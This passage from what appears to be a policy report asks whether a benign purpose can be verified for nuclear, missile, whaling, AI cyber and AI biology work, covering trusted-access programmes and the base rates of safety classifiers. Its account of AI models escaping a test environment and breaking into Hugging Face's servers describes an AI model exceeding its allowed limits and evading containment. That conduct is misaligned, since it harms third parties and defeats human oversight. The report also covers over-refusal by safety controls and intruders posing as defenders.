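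Other scholars give more credit to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the change to the rockets' designs and launch sites, not to better American cameras. Both probably mattered, since analysts can learn from a silo only if a satellite can photograph it.

Civilian and military satellites became harder to tell apart over time. When governments banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, American officials were confident that they could recognise an armed satellite, and the treaty included no inspections. In the 1970s spacecraft became able to meet and dock with one another, which meant that a craft built to repair satellites could also be used to wreck them.

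The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as a civilian vehicle. They refused, though they struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. They had similar worries about Soviet spacecraft. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could help, but the "disclosure of information" might endanger other American military and civilian work in space.

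Cold War hostility may also have contributed to the failure of the talks on anti-satellite weapons, but it cannot fully explain it. The two governments signed an agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress.

### Taking dangerous work away from governments

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, produced a plan to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, chaired its panel of technical advisers, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The advisers concluded that inspection alone would not work if governments remained free to build their own nuclear plants.

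They gave several reasons. Each country would want the materials for its own industry, and the same materials could be used in bombs. Inspectors would have to follow uranium through many plants, with little more than police powers. Good scientists would not want such a job, so the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were watching. Even a government that meant well could change its mind after building up a stock of material.

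The Acheson-Lilienthal report divided nuclear work by danger. Governments and companies could use small research reactors and radioactive materials for medicine. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that made bomb material. Since no country would have the right to run such a plant, finding a country running one would prove a violation, whatever the plant was for.

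In return, the plan offered governments a share in the benefits of nuclear power, which the authority would develop. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. The advisers also expected that the boundary between safe and dangerous work would need revision as knowledge grew. They were too optimistic about some technical matters, especially the idea that operators could make plutonium unusable in weapons by mixing it with other forms of the element.

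The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. It was also reluctant to let a foreign authority run mines and factories on its territory, and the plan failed. The objections were mostly about power and secrecy, so the plan's failure does not show that the advisers' reasoning about inspection was wrong.

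### Should Iran enrich any uranium?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later took the opposite approach by allowing countries to enrich their own uranium if they accepted inspections and did not build nuclear explosives. Iran's programme has made that approach much harder to sustain.

Most power reactors need uranium containing up to about 5 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily, while a weapon usually needs about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent, and raising that to 5 per cent takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed for weapons material. A government with a large civilian plant therefore has little enrichment work left if it decides to make weapons material.

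Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years and to keep only a small stock of it. The enrichment limit applied whatever the purpose, so Iran could not exceed it even for a research reactor. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent.

The stricter demand is that Iran enrich no uranium. FDD (2026), a Washington institute that favours heavy pressure on Iran, argues that allowing any enrichment would leave Iran able to build a bomb later, perhaps under an American president less willing to use force. Another argument for a complete ban, similar to the one made in 1946, is that a single working centrifuge would be a violation.

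The Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* says that an effective agreement doesn't require Iran to give up all enrichment, and it describes a compromise that the United States reportedly offered in 2025. Under it, Iran would have kept limited enrichment until a shared regional plant could replace it. Giving up enrichment might do little harm to Iran's civilian power supply, since many countries run reactors on imported fuel and Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only nuclear power station. The Stimson Center points out, however, that Iran has lost billions of dollars to sanctions, as well as some of its scientists, because of the programme. It thinks that letting Iran keep enrichment would be reasonable if Iran accepted new safeguards.

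In talks in February 2026, the United States demanded that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept terms that would never expire. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that Iran offered instead to limit enrichment to 1.5 per cent or pause it for some years. Two days after that report, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In later talks, the two sides also disagreed over how long a pause should last. Ynet's *Iran rejects 20-year enrichment moratorium; Vance says talks advanced* reports that the United States proposed twenty years and Iran offered five.

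According to American officials cited in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), a memorandum in June called on Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. It left the future of enrichment to further negotiations. In October Vice President JD Vance asked only for a "meaningful" cut in capacity, and Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Washington had dropped its demand for zero enrichment. Vance asked why a country that did not want a bomb would need uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Comparing enrichment levels with civilian needs is a good objective test, much like comparing Iraq's imports of growth medium with the needs of its hospitals, but it supports a low ceiling better than a complete ban.

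By December 2026 the two sides had not settled the question. American strikes in June 2025 had halted enrichment, but Iran had since kept inspectors away from the damaged sites and from a newer underground one. According to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026), about 441 kilograms of enriched uranium remained in question in November, and President Trump said that month that he did not need a nuclear deal. That stock would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

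Iran also rejects the legal basis for a limit. On 6 December its mission in Vienna said that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor any other binding instrument set a ceiling of 3 per cent, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The treaty sets no such ceiling, but the claim about other instruments depends on whether older UN Security Council orders are back in force. From 2006 those orders required Iran to suspend all enrichment, whatever its purpose. The 2015 deal lifted them, and Britain, France and Germany moved to restore them in 2025. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran, Russia and China call the move invalid and say that all the restrictions ended on 18 October 2025.

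### Two ways to forbid a missile

The Security Council has used very different wording for North Korean and Iranian rockets. In 2006 it demanded that North Korea stop launching ballistic missiles. North Korea fired a long-range rocket in April 2009 and said it was launching a satellite. Russia and China were reluctant to call this a violation, since a satellite launcher is arguably not a missile.

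Two months later, the Council closed the gap with Resolution 1874, which prohibited "any launch using ballistic missile technology". Every rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses such technology, so the ban covers launching a weather satellite as well as a warhead. Engineers can learn a great deal about missile engines, guidance and stage separation from a satellite launch, although a missile also needs a heat shield that will survive re-entry.

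Looser wording caused trouble again in 2012. In a deal announced on 29 February, North Korea promised to stop launching long-range missiles and the United States prepared to send 240,000 tonnes of food aid. Within three weeks, North Korea announced that it would launch another satellite. American negotiators said they had warned North Korea that a satellite launch would break the deal, but the published promise did not mention satellites. The rocket failed shortly after take-off in April, and the United States cancelled the food aid.

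The broad UN ban made North Korea's violations easy to prove but did not stop them. North Korea reached orbit in December 2012 and launched a reconnaissance satellite in November 2023. It says every country has a right to use space. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

In 2010, a UN Security Council resolution prohibited Iran from working on ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". After the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council only called upon Iran not to work on missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering them. This weakened the rule by turning a prohibition into a request, and the word "designed" made the rule depend on the missiles' purpose again.

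Western governments argued that any missile able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres could deliver a nuclear weapon, and treated that capability as evidence that it was designed to do so. Iran answered that it had designed its missiles for conventional warheads, and Russia agreed that nobody had shown otherwise. Iran continued to test missiles, and the Council never agreed that Iran had ignored the request. The provision expired in 2023. An inspector can measure a missile's range and payload, but would need the designers' papers, or perhaps their private conversations, to learn what warhead they intended it to carry.

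A complete ban on Iranian missiles would have faced a different objection. Vance told reporters in June 2026 that no country could be denied a capacity for self-defence, according to Xinhua's *Key takeaways from Vance on U.S.-Iran peace deal* (2026). Governments can more easily demand a complete ban on an activity that has little lawful use.

Section T of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal covered work that could help Iran design a bomb. It banned explosively driven neutron sources and computer models of nuclear explosive devices outright. It also banned certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras suitable for bomb research, unless a commission of the deal's members approved a non-nuclear use in advance and Iran accepted monitoring. Oil companies and conventional weapons laboratories use related equipment, so an outright ban on these items would have gone further than necessary. The approval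 requirement meant Iran had to justify using them before it started.

Section T was weaker on verification. A computer model can fit on a laptop, which makes it hard to detect, and Russia disputed whether UN inspectors had any authority to check this part of the deal. Iran never asked the commission to approve any equipment under Section T, which might mean that it needed none or that it had not declared what it had.

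### How a court judged scientific whaling

A whaling case provides the best argument for still judging activities by their purpose. Members of the International Whaling Commission stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, but their treaty allowed any government to permit killing whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan then ran research hunts in the Antarctic and sold the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

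The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, not what Japanese officials privately wanted. They examined how Japan had chosen its methods and sample sizes, how many whales it had actually killed, and what research the programme had produced. The treaty allowed Japan to sell the meat, so the sales did not decide the case.

Japan's whaling programme, which began in 2005, aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Its scientists said they needed all three species to study how the animals competed for food. But the hunters killed no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons, and the programme continued with the same aims. The minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13. It was hard to see why the plan required 850 minke whales if 103 were enough for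 useful science, or why Japan still regarded the research as sound if they were not.

Japan had also roughly doubled the earlier minke target without explaining convincingly why it needed so many, and the judges found no proper study of whether researchers could use non-lethal methods. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales. In March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the hunt was not "for purposes of" research and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. The judges accepted that the programme involved some science, so they could reject Japan's justification without accusing its scientists of fraud.

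The conditions in this case favoured an objective test, and few weapons programmes offer similar ones. Japan had published its research plan and reported its catches, so the evidence was hard to dispute. It had also accepted the court's authority and could open its files without exposing military secrets.

Even so, the ruling came nine years after the programme began, and it covered only that programme, so Japan could design another. Japan withdrew its consent to future cases of this kind, then started a new Antarctic programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales. In 2019 it left the whaling commission, ended its Antarctic hunts and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

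### When a category ban seems to work

The whaling case shows that officials can sometimes judge purpose well from a programme's design and results. Where they cannot, five conditions seem to favour banning the whole category: the activity brings little civilian benefit, outsiders can detect it whatever its purpose, someone has already abused the civilian label, governments get something in return for accepting the ban, and they can reopen the question later. These conditions are inferred from the cases below, which are too few to establish a rule.

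| Proposed or actual ban | Small civilian benefit | Detectable act | Earlier abuse | Compensation | Way to reopen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National production of bomb material, 1946 | No, hopes for nuclear power were high | Large plants only | No | Shared power and plants | Yes | Rejected |
| Nuclear explosives for countries without them, 1968 | Uncertain at the time | Explosions yes, manufacture less so | No | Help with nuclear energy and promised explosions | Yes | Nearly universal, with a few important exceptions |
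| All nuclear explosions, 1996 | Yes | Yes, except perhaps very small ones | India's test in 1974 | Very little | Yes, but by consensus | Widely observed, not legally in force |
| North Korean launches, 2009 | Modest | Yes | Missile work alongside satellite launches | Occasional offers | Yes, through the Security Council | North Korea ignores it |
| Iranian enrichment, as demanded in 2026 | Small for now | Poorly, if the plant is secret | Secret sites and past weapons research | Fuel or relief from sanctions | Disputed | No agreement |

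Banning a whole category of activity seems to depend heavily on its civilian benefit being small. By 1996 the American and Soviet programmes had shown that peaceful nuclear explosions were worth little. In 1946, by contrast, governments were asked to give up control of what many expected to become a major source of energy. Iran fits this pattern less well. It would lose little electricity by not enriching uranium, but it values its independence and perhaps the option of a weapon, neither of which is counted in an estimate of civilian benefit.

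Detectability also seems to matter, though detecting a violation helps only if somebody is willing to respond. North Korea is the clearest exception to the pattern, since its launches are easy to see and the Security Council can lift the ban if North Korea complies. The Council imposed the ban on a government that had not agreed to it and wanted missiles more than anything it was offered.

Banning a whole category of activity does not appear to require earlier abuse. Governments prohibited peaceful nuclear explosives for most countries in 1968, six years before India's test. Compensation is not essential, since the 1996 ban offered almost none, and it is not always enough, since the 1946 plan was generous and still failed. Allowing the question to be reopened later seems to help conclude a negotiation, as it did with China in 1996. It would probably not have rescued the 1946 plan, because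 the Soviet Union objected to what it would have had to give up at the start.

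## Can a defensive purpose be verified for AI cyber capabilities?

A ban on looking for software flaws would fail the first of the conditions that seem to favour a category ban, because the civilian benefit is enormous. Banks, hospitals and phone makers depend on people who find weaknesses before criminals do. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes defenders who use AI to find flaws in source code and an attacker who used it to test malicious programs against security products. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing how good a generative model is at attack or defence. Governments and AI companies have mostly tried to sort the users instead.

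### From a flaw to a repair or a break-in

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's records. A maintainer and a spy look for such mistakes in much the same way. They study the code, guess where it might go wrong and test the guess. They then have to prove that the flaw matters, usually by writing a program that takes advantage of it, called an exploit, and running it on a test machine.

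A request for an exploit is weak evidence of bad intent, because defenders also need exploits to prove that reported flaws are real. Software maintainers receive many false alarms. According to Anthropic, when it and security firms checked 1,752 serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software, about 9 per cent were not real.

Defenders and attackers act differently only after they find a flaw in software. A defender reports it to the maintainers, who write a repair, called a patch, for users to install, whereas an attacker tells nobody, because the exploit stops working on every machine that has the patch. Outsiders can learn most about a finder's purpose by watching whether a report and a patch follow.

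A developer can have defensive reasons for not immediately disclosing a flaw it has found. By convention, people who find flaws give the software's maintainers 90 days before publishing them. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious open-source flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. An intelligence agency building a stockpile would also hold hundreds of confirmed, unreported flaws, so such a backlog alone doesn't show whether its holder's purpose is defensive.

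Anthropic offered a partial answer to this problem when it launched Glasswing. For many unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the hash, but anyone who later sees the document can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Once Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can confirm that it knew about the flaw in April and see how long the repair took. A hash whose details remain unpublished after several years would be suspicious. But the method covers only the flaws that a finder chooses to register, and someone hoarding flaws would not register them.

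Reporting a flaw can also help attackers. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their products within 48 hours of learning of them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, that this information could reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. A researcher who tells a Chinese vendor about a flaw may therefore also be informing Chinese intelligence.

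### One government, both uses

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects sensitive American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons both to report a software flaw and to keep it secret. In November 2017 the White House published the rules for making this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA, consider how many people use the software and how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations. If they keep a flaw secret, they reconsider the decision each year.

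A flaw under review has no purpose until these officials decide on one, and they may change their decision a year later.

Outsiders can check very little about which software flaws the US government discloses and which it keeps. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws it had reviewed internally, and that vendors had already fixed some of the rest. The few it kept may have been the most useful ones. An unclassified report for the 2023 fiscal year listed 39 disclosures, including ten flaws first considered in earlier years, but did not say how many flaws were kept. The published rules also let agencies leave flaws out of the review if they learned about them under secrecy agreements with foreign partners or companies.

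Keeping a software flaw secret can harm the government's own side. The NSA reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for about five years before warning the company, which issued a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit. In May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack.

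Defenders sometimes break into other people's networks too. Ben Buchanan, a scholar who later advised the White House on AI, argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states do this partly to learn what attacks are coming. They have to start early, because getting in takes time and may be impossible once a crisis begins. A government that discovers intruders can't tell whether they came to watch or to prepare an attack, since both begin the same way and an intruder collecting information can often switch to causing damage. It has good reason to assume the worst and break into the other side's networks in return.

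The *New York Times* reported in January 2015 that the NSA had got into North Korean networks well before North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and that this access had helped the United States identify the attacker. North Korean officials would hardly have seen the intrusion as defensive if they had found it. Buchanan's argument is in one way stronger than Rosato's general scepticism about intentions, because it does not depend on anyone lying.

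Governments have been finding foreign spies in their networks for decades, mostly without dramatic escalation. They can sometimes judge an intruder's purpose from the choice of target. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers they linked to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of water, power and transport companies. Those networks held little worth stealing, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Judging by target worked here because the targets were so unusual for espionage. An intruder in a foreign ministry's email would have been much harder to classify.

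### Export rules and hacking laws

Lawmakers have tried to separate defensive tools from offensive ones for a quarter of a century. In December 2013 the 41 governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added a control on "intrusion software". They were worried about companies selling spyware to governments for use against dissidents. Their definition covered software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections to take data or run outside instructions. Exporters would need licences for systems that create or operate such software, and for the technology used to develop it.

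Security researchers objected that this described their own work. A researcher's exploit does the same things as a spy's, and the word "technology" could include an email explaining a flaw to a maintainer in another country. After the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. HP withdrew that year from a contest in Tokyo that paid researchers for revealing flaws in phones, because it was difficult to get export licences in time. The Commerce Department dropped its draft, and the United States went back to the other governments to renegotiate.

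In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or for responding to an attack from their export controls on intrusion software. The definition of disclosure still refers to purpose, since the exchange must aim to resolve the flaw, but it also requires the recipient to be responsible for repairing the flaw or coordinating the repair. An official can check the recipient's role without knowing the sender's intent.

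The Commerce Department followed in 2022 with a licence exception for cybersecurity exports, which lets exporters send intrusion tools to most countries without a licence. They still need one for many government customers in countries such as China and Russia, and they can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on computers without the owner's permission. This is an end-use control, a rule that depends on who the recipient is and what they will do with the item. It spares honest researchers most of the paperwork, but exporters have to judge what recipients plan to do with the tool.

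Criminal law has faced the same problem. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires its members to punish people who make or sell programs "designed or adapted primarily" for crimes such as breaking into computers, if they intend someone to use the programs for such a crime. It exempts authorised testing. According to the official commentary, the drafters considered covering only tools with no lawful use, but thought that prosecutors would almost never be able to prove that a tool had none. They also rejected covering every tool that could be used for a crime, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone.

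Germany's version, section 202c of the criminal code, caused more alarm. Since August 2007 it has criminalized preparing certain computer crimes by making or obtaining programs whose purpose is to commit them. Some developers stopped publishing their tools in Germany because a prosecutor might see a criminal purpose in any good testing program. Three people, including the head of a security firm and a university teacher, filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

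In May 2009 the court dismissed their complaints because the law did not threaten them. The judges said a program falls under the section only if its maker meant it for crime and that intention shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal customers. A program that is merely suitable for crime is lawful. The security firm also tested its clients' defences with genuine malicious software, but its staff had permission and did not intend to commit an offence. The judges in the whaling case five years later also looked for outward signs of purpose.

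AI developers would seldom break these rules. Nobody designs a general-purpose model primarily for break-ins, so under the German test it would be a lawful tool that some people misuse. Specialised cyber models are closer to what the rules prohibit, since OpenAI trained one, GPT-5.6-Cyber, partly to develop exploits. But OpenAI offers it only to approved customers for authorised work, and the German judges named marketing as one sign of a tool's purpose. The offender is then the user who breaks into someone's computer, who can usually be prosecuted only after the harm has happened.

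### Who may use the strongest models?

AI companies have to decide whether a user's purpose is defensive before any harm happens. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's ordinary models block most cyber work and that users who need more access can apply for it.

Anthropic and OpenAI at first took different approaches. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its launch partners and just over 40 other organisations. A week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI added levels of verification to its programme, with a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, available at the highest level. OpenAI wanted to make defensive tools widely available while keeping attackers out.

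The two approaches have since converged. Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries in June, and in October it opened its lowest tier, which includes a later Mythos model, to individuals. OpenAI says its programme, now called Daybreak, has 2,000 approved organisations. The table summarises the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in OpenAI's guide to Daybreak.

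| Tier | Open to | What applicants supply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, a statement about account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of real testing work, such as an accreditation, and a statement that they run background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and a reason why the tier below is not enough |
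| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or trust information and the planned defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Similar information, with a separate approval for the newest cyber model |

Approval greatly affects what a user can get a model to do. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as developing exploits. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the general model completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95 per cent. Much of the gap reflects what each model is permitted to do. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company trained an earlier cyber model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more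 capable.

Identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic may ask an individual for a passport or similar document and a live selfie. In an April blog post, the programmer Simon Willison described a similar check by OpenAI, in which an outside firm processes a photo of an official ID, though he found the announcement hard to follow (Willison, 2026). With an ID check, the company knows whom to blame, which deters people with something to lose, but it still doesn't know what a user intends.

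Evidence about an organisation is more useful, particularly when a third party keeps the record. Anthropic prefers links to public registries and certification bodies, and warns applicants that a screenshot usually isn't enough. UN inspectors in Iraq trusted suppliers' invoices for a similar reason. An accredited testing firm with years of clients would be expensive to fake, although an intelligence service could afford to try. A criminal could also steal an employee's password, so both companies demand stronger account security for their more sensitive tiers.

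Conduct is harder to check. Anthropic normally stores requests from everyone in the programme so it can check them for misuse, but some customers are exempt because they don't want an outside company to keep their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new tool for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

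Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI routinely checks that users have permission to test each target. In-house teams that apply for Anthropic's middle tier must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but the published conditions don't require them to send Anthropic each approval. OpenAI wrote in May that broader access would require more confidence about who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

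The published conditions also do not require users to prove that they report the flaws they find, although reporting is the best available sign of a defensive purpose. The closest they come is to let testing firms support their application with a recent credit in the public catalogue of known flaws. A credit shows that a firm has disclosed at least one flaw, but not whether it will disclose others it finds.

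Some of the conduct rules depend on the user's purpose. Anthropic prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", a rule that will catch only users who disclose that intent. OpenAI's definition of abuse includes dual-use activity with malicious intent or without proper permission. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that state-linked intruders had posed as defensive testers while using its model.

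### Access for NATO

A developer may know exactly who some customers are without knowing what they use its models for. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that the alliance's communications agency was giving NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models to help protect allied networks. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). That is heavy use, but its purpose can't be determined from the number of tokens.

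Earlier that month, OpenAI helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, in an exercise, according to Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*. Fox and Lion (2026), in *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month*, identify the exercise as Crossed Swords, in Tallinn, and say the agents were for "cyber operations". Crossed Swords trains people to play the attacker. This may well fit a defensive purpose, since defenders need opponents to practise against, but the participants could use the same skills against a real opponent.

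The European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, produced better evidence through the same programme. It found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the fixes for all four are public, so anyone can inspect them. NATO can't easily offer the same kind of evidence for work on its own classified networks, even if that work is entirely defensive.

### When nearly everyone is honest

Companies also use classifiers, programs that label each request as harmful or harmless. When malicious requests are rare, even a good classifier can flag mostly legitimate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious and that a classifier labels 95 per cent of each kind correctly. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are malicious, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 legitimate requests, or 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged requests, or about 2 per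 cent, are malicious.

If the company refuses every flagged request, it turns away roughly 53 honest requests for each malicious one. It would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 20 honest requests to about 1 in 1,050 for half of the flagged requests to be malicious.

Vetting users reduces the danger but makes each flag less likely to be correct. If only 1 request in 10,000 from approved users is malicious, fewer than 1 in 500 of the requests that the same classifier flags will be malicious. Investigators who see hundreds of false flags in a row may stop looking carefully.

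A second check would help if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the original numbers, running an equally accurate, independent check on the flagged requests would raise the malicious share of those still flagged to about 27 per cent. In practice the errors are likely to overlap, because a professional tester sends many alarming requests for the same legitimate reason, and the tenth adds little evidence to the first. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a contract with the owner of the target system, would help more.

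The assumed accuracy of 95 per cent may also be too high for this kind of work. A classifier given only text can't distinguish between two people who type the same words for different reasons, such as Otto, the reporter, and a criminal looking for the same WordPress flaw. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in June that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally. Anthropic's ordinary models still block some legitimate programming by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that security workers had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

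### The American debate over access and attack

In July 2026 these refusals hindered the response to a real attack. AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team tried to use commercial AI services to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the services' safety controls blocked the work because the log contained the intruder's commands. The team then used a Chinese model that it could run itself, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

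In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) cites this case to argue for wider access. He argues that attackers can use stolen accounts or models without safeguards, while American defenders have to go through approval and procurement. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he declares a commercial interest in the access rules. He concedes much of the opposing argument, namely that the danger is real and that intruders can steal a verified user's credentials.

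The argument for wider access is strongest for people responding to an attack. They can show that one has happened, and explaining an old attack gives them less new power than developing an exploit would. The argument is weaker for people looking for flaws, because maintainers already have more flaws than they can repair and more users would find still more. Anthropic (2026), announcing its Cyber Mission in October, admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Despite this backlog, Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, because other companies may soon release similar models without safeguards.

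Others in Washington want companies to help the government act against adversaries. An August 2026 White House memorandum will allow vetted American companies to carry out specified cyber-surveillance of foreign criminal organisations, with written government approval for every operation. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, supports the idea because companies own much of the necessary technology and governments would waste money rebuilding it. On this view, companies can supply the skill while public officials keep authority and responsibility. Bearman (2026), in *AI-Cyber Operations*, argues that the United States can take the lead in AI cyber operations only if government and industry create suitable safeguards.

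Written approval leaves a record of who authorised an operation and against whom, which a trusted access programme usually lacks. But the approval comes from the US government, and a foreign government may regard an operation against a target on its territory as an ordinary break-in. A company that accepts such work will also find it harder to persuade foreign customers that its other access to their systems is purely defensive.

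Anthropic reviews every application for its highest cyber tier in collaboration with the US government, which has good information about who is trustworthy and a legitimate interest in protecting power grids and banks. The same government also decides which software flaws to keep secret for its own operations. A foreign rival cannot confirm that officials keep these two roles separate, even if they do.

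## Can a benign purpose be verified for AI work in biology?

Biologists rarely leave evidence of their purpose as clear as the patch that usually follows a security researcher's report of a software flaw, which outsiders can inspect. A team that learns why a virus spreads may need ten years to turn the finding into a vaccine, and in the meantime anyone who wants the virus to spread can read the team's paper. Officials and AI companies have therefore relied more on rules about the work itself than on judgments of purpose.

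### Advice and design

General models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, can explain a laboratory technique or suggest why an experiment failed. Specialised models, often called biological design tools, learn from DNA or protein sequences and can propose new ones. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such a tool to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Doctors hope to use viruses of this kind against antibiotic-resistant infections.

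A claim that a general model has a benign purpose is mostly a claim about its users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme.

For a biological design tool, a claim of benign purpose also covers the developer's choices, such as which organisms to include in the training data. Those choices are easier to inspect than a user's motives, but they don't show that the purpose is benign, because people designing medicines and people designing poisons both want molecules that act strongly on the body. The tool's output is also only a string of letters until a laboratory makes the molecule, so whether the use is benign depends largely on who makes it and why.

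A 2023 US executive order required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, regardless of the model's purpose. The order has since been rescinded (Peppin et al., 2025).

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Fable 5 therefore passed requests in whole subjects, including virology and toxicology, to a weaker model, whatever the user's reason for asking. This blocked much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut blocks by about 85 per cent but kept the restriction on dual-use work. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists still couldn't use Fable for drug development.

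### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on whether general models help beginners comes from a randomised trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They gave 76 people access to the internet only, and 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

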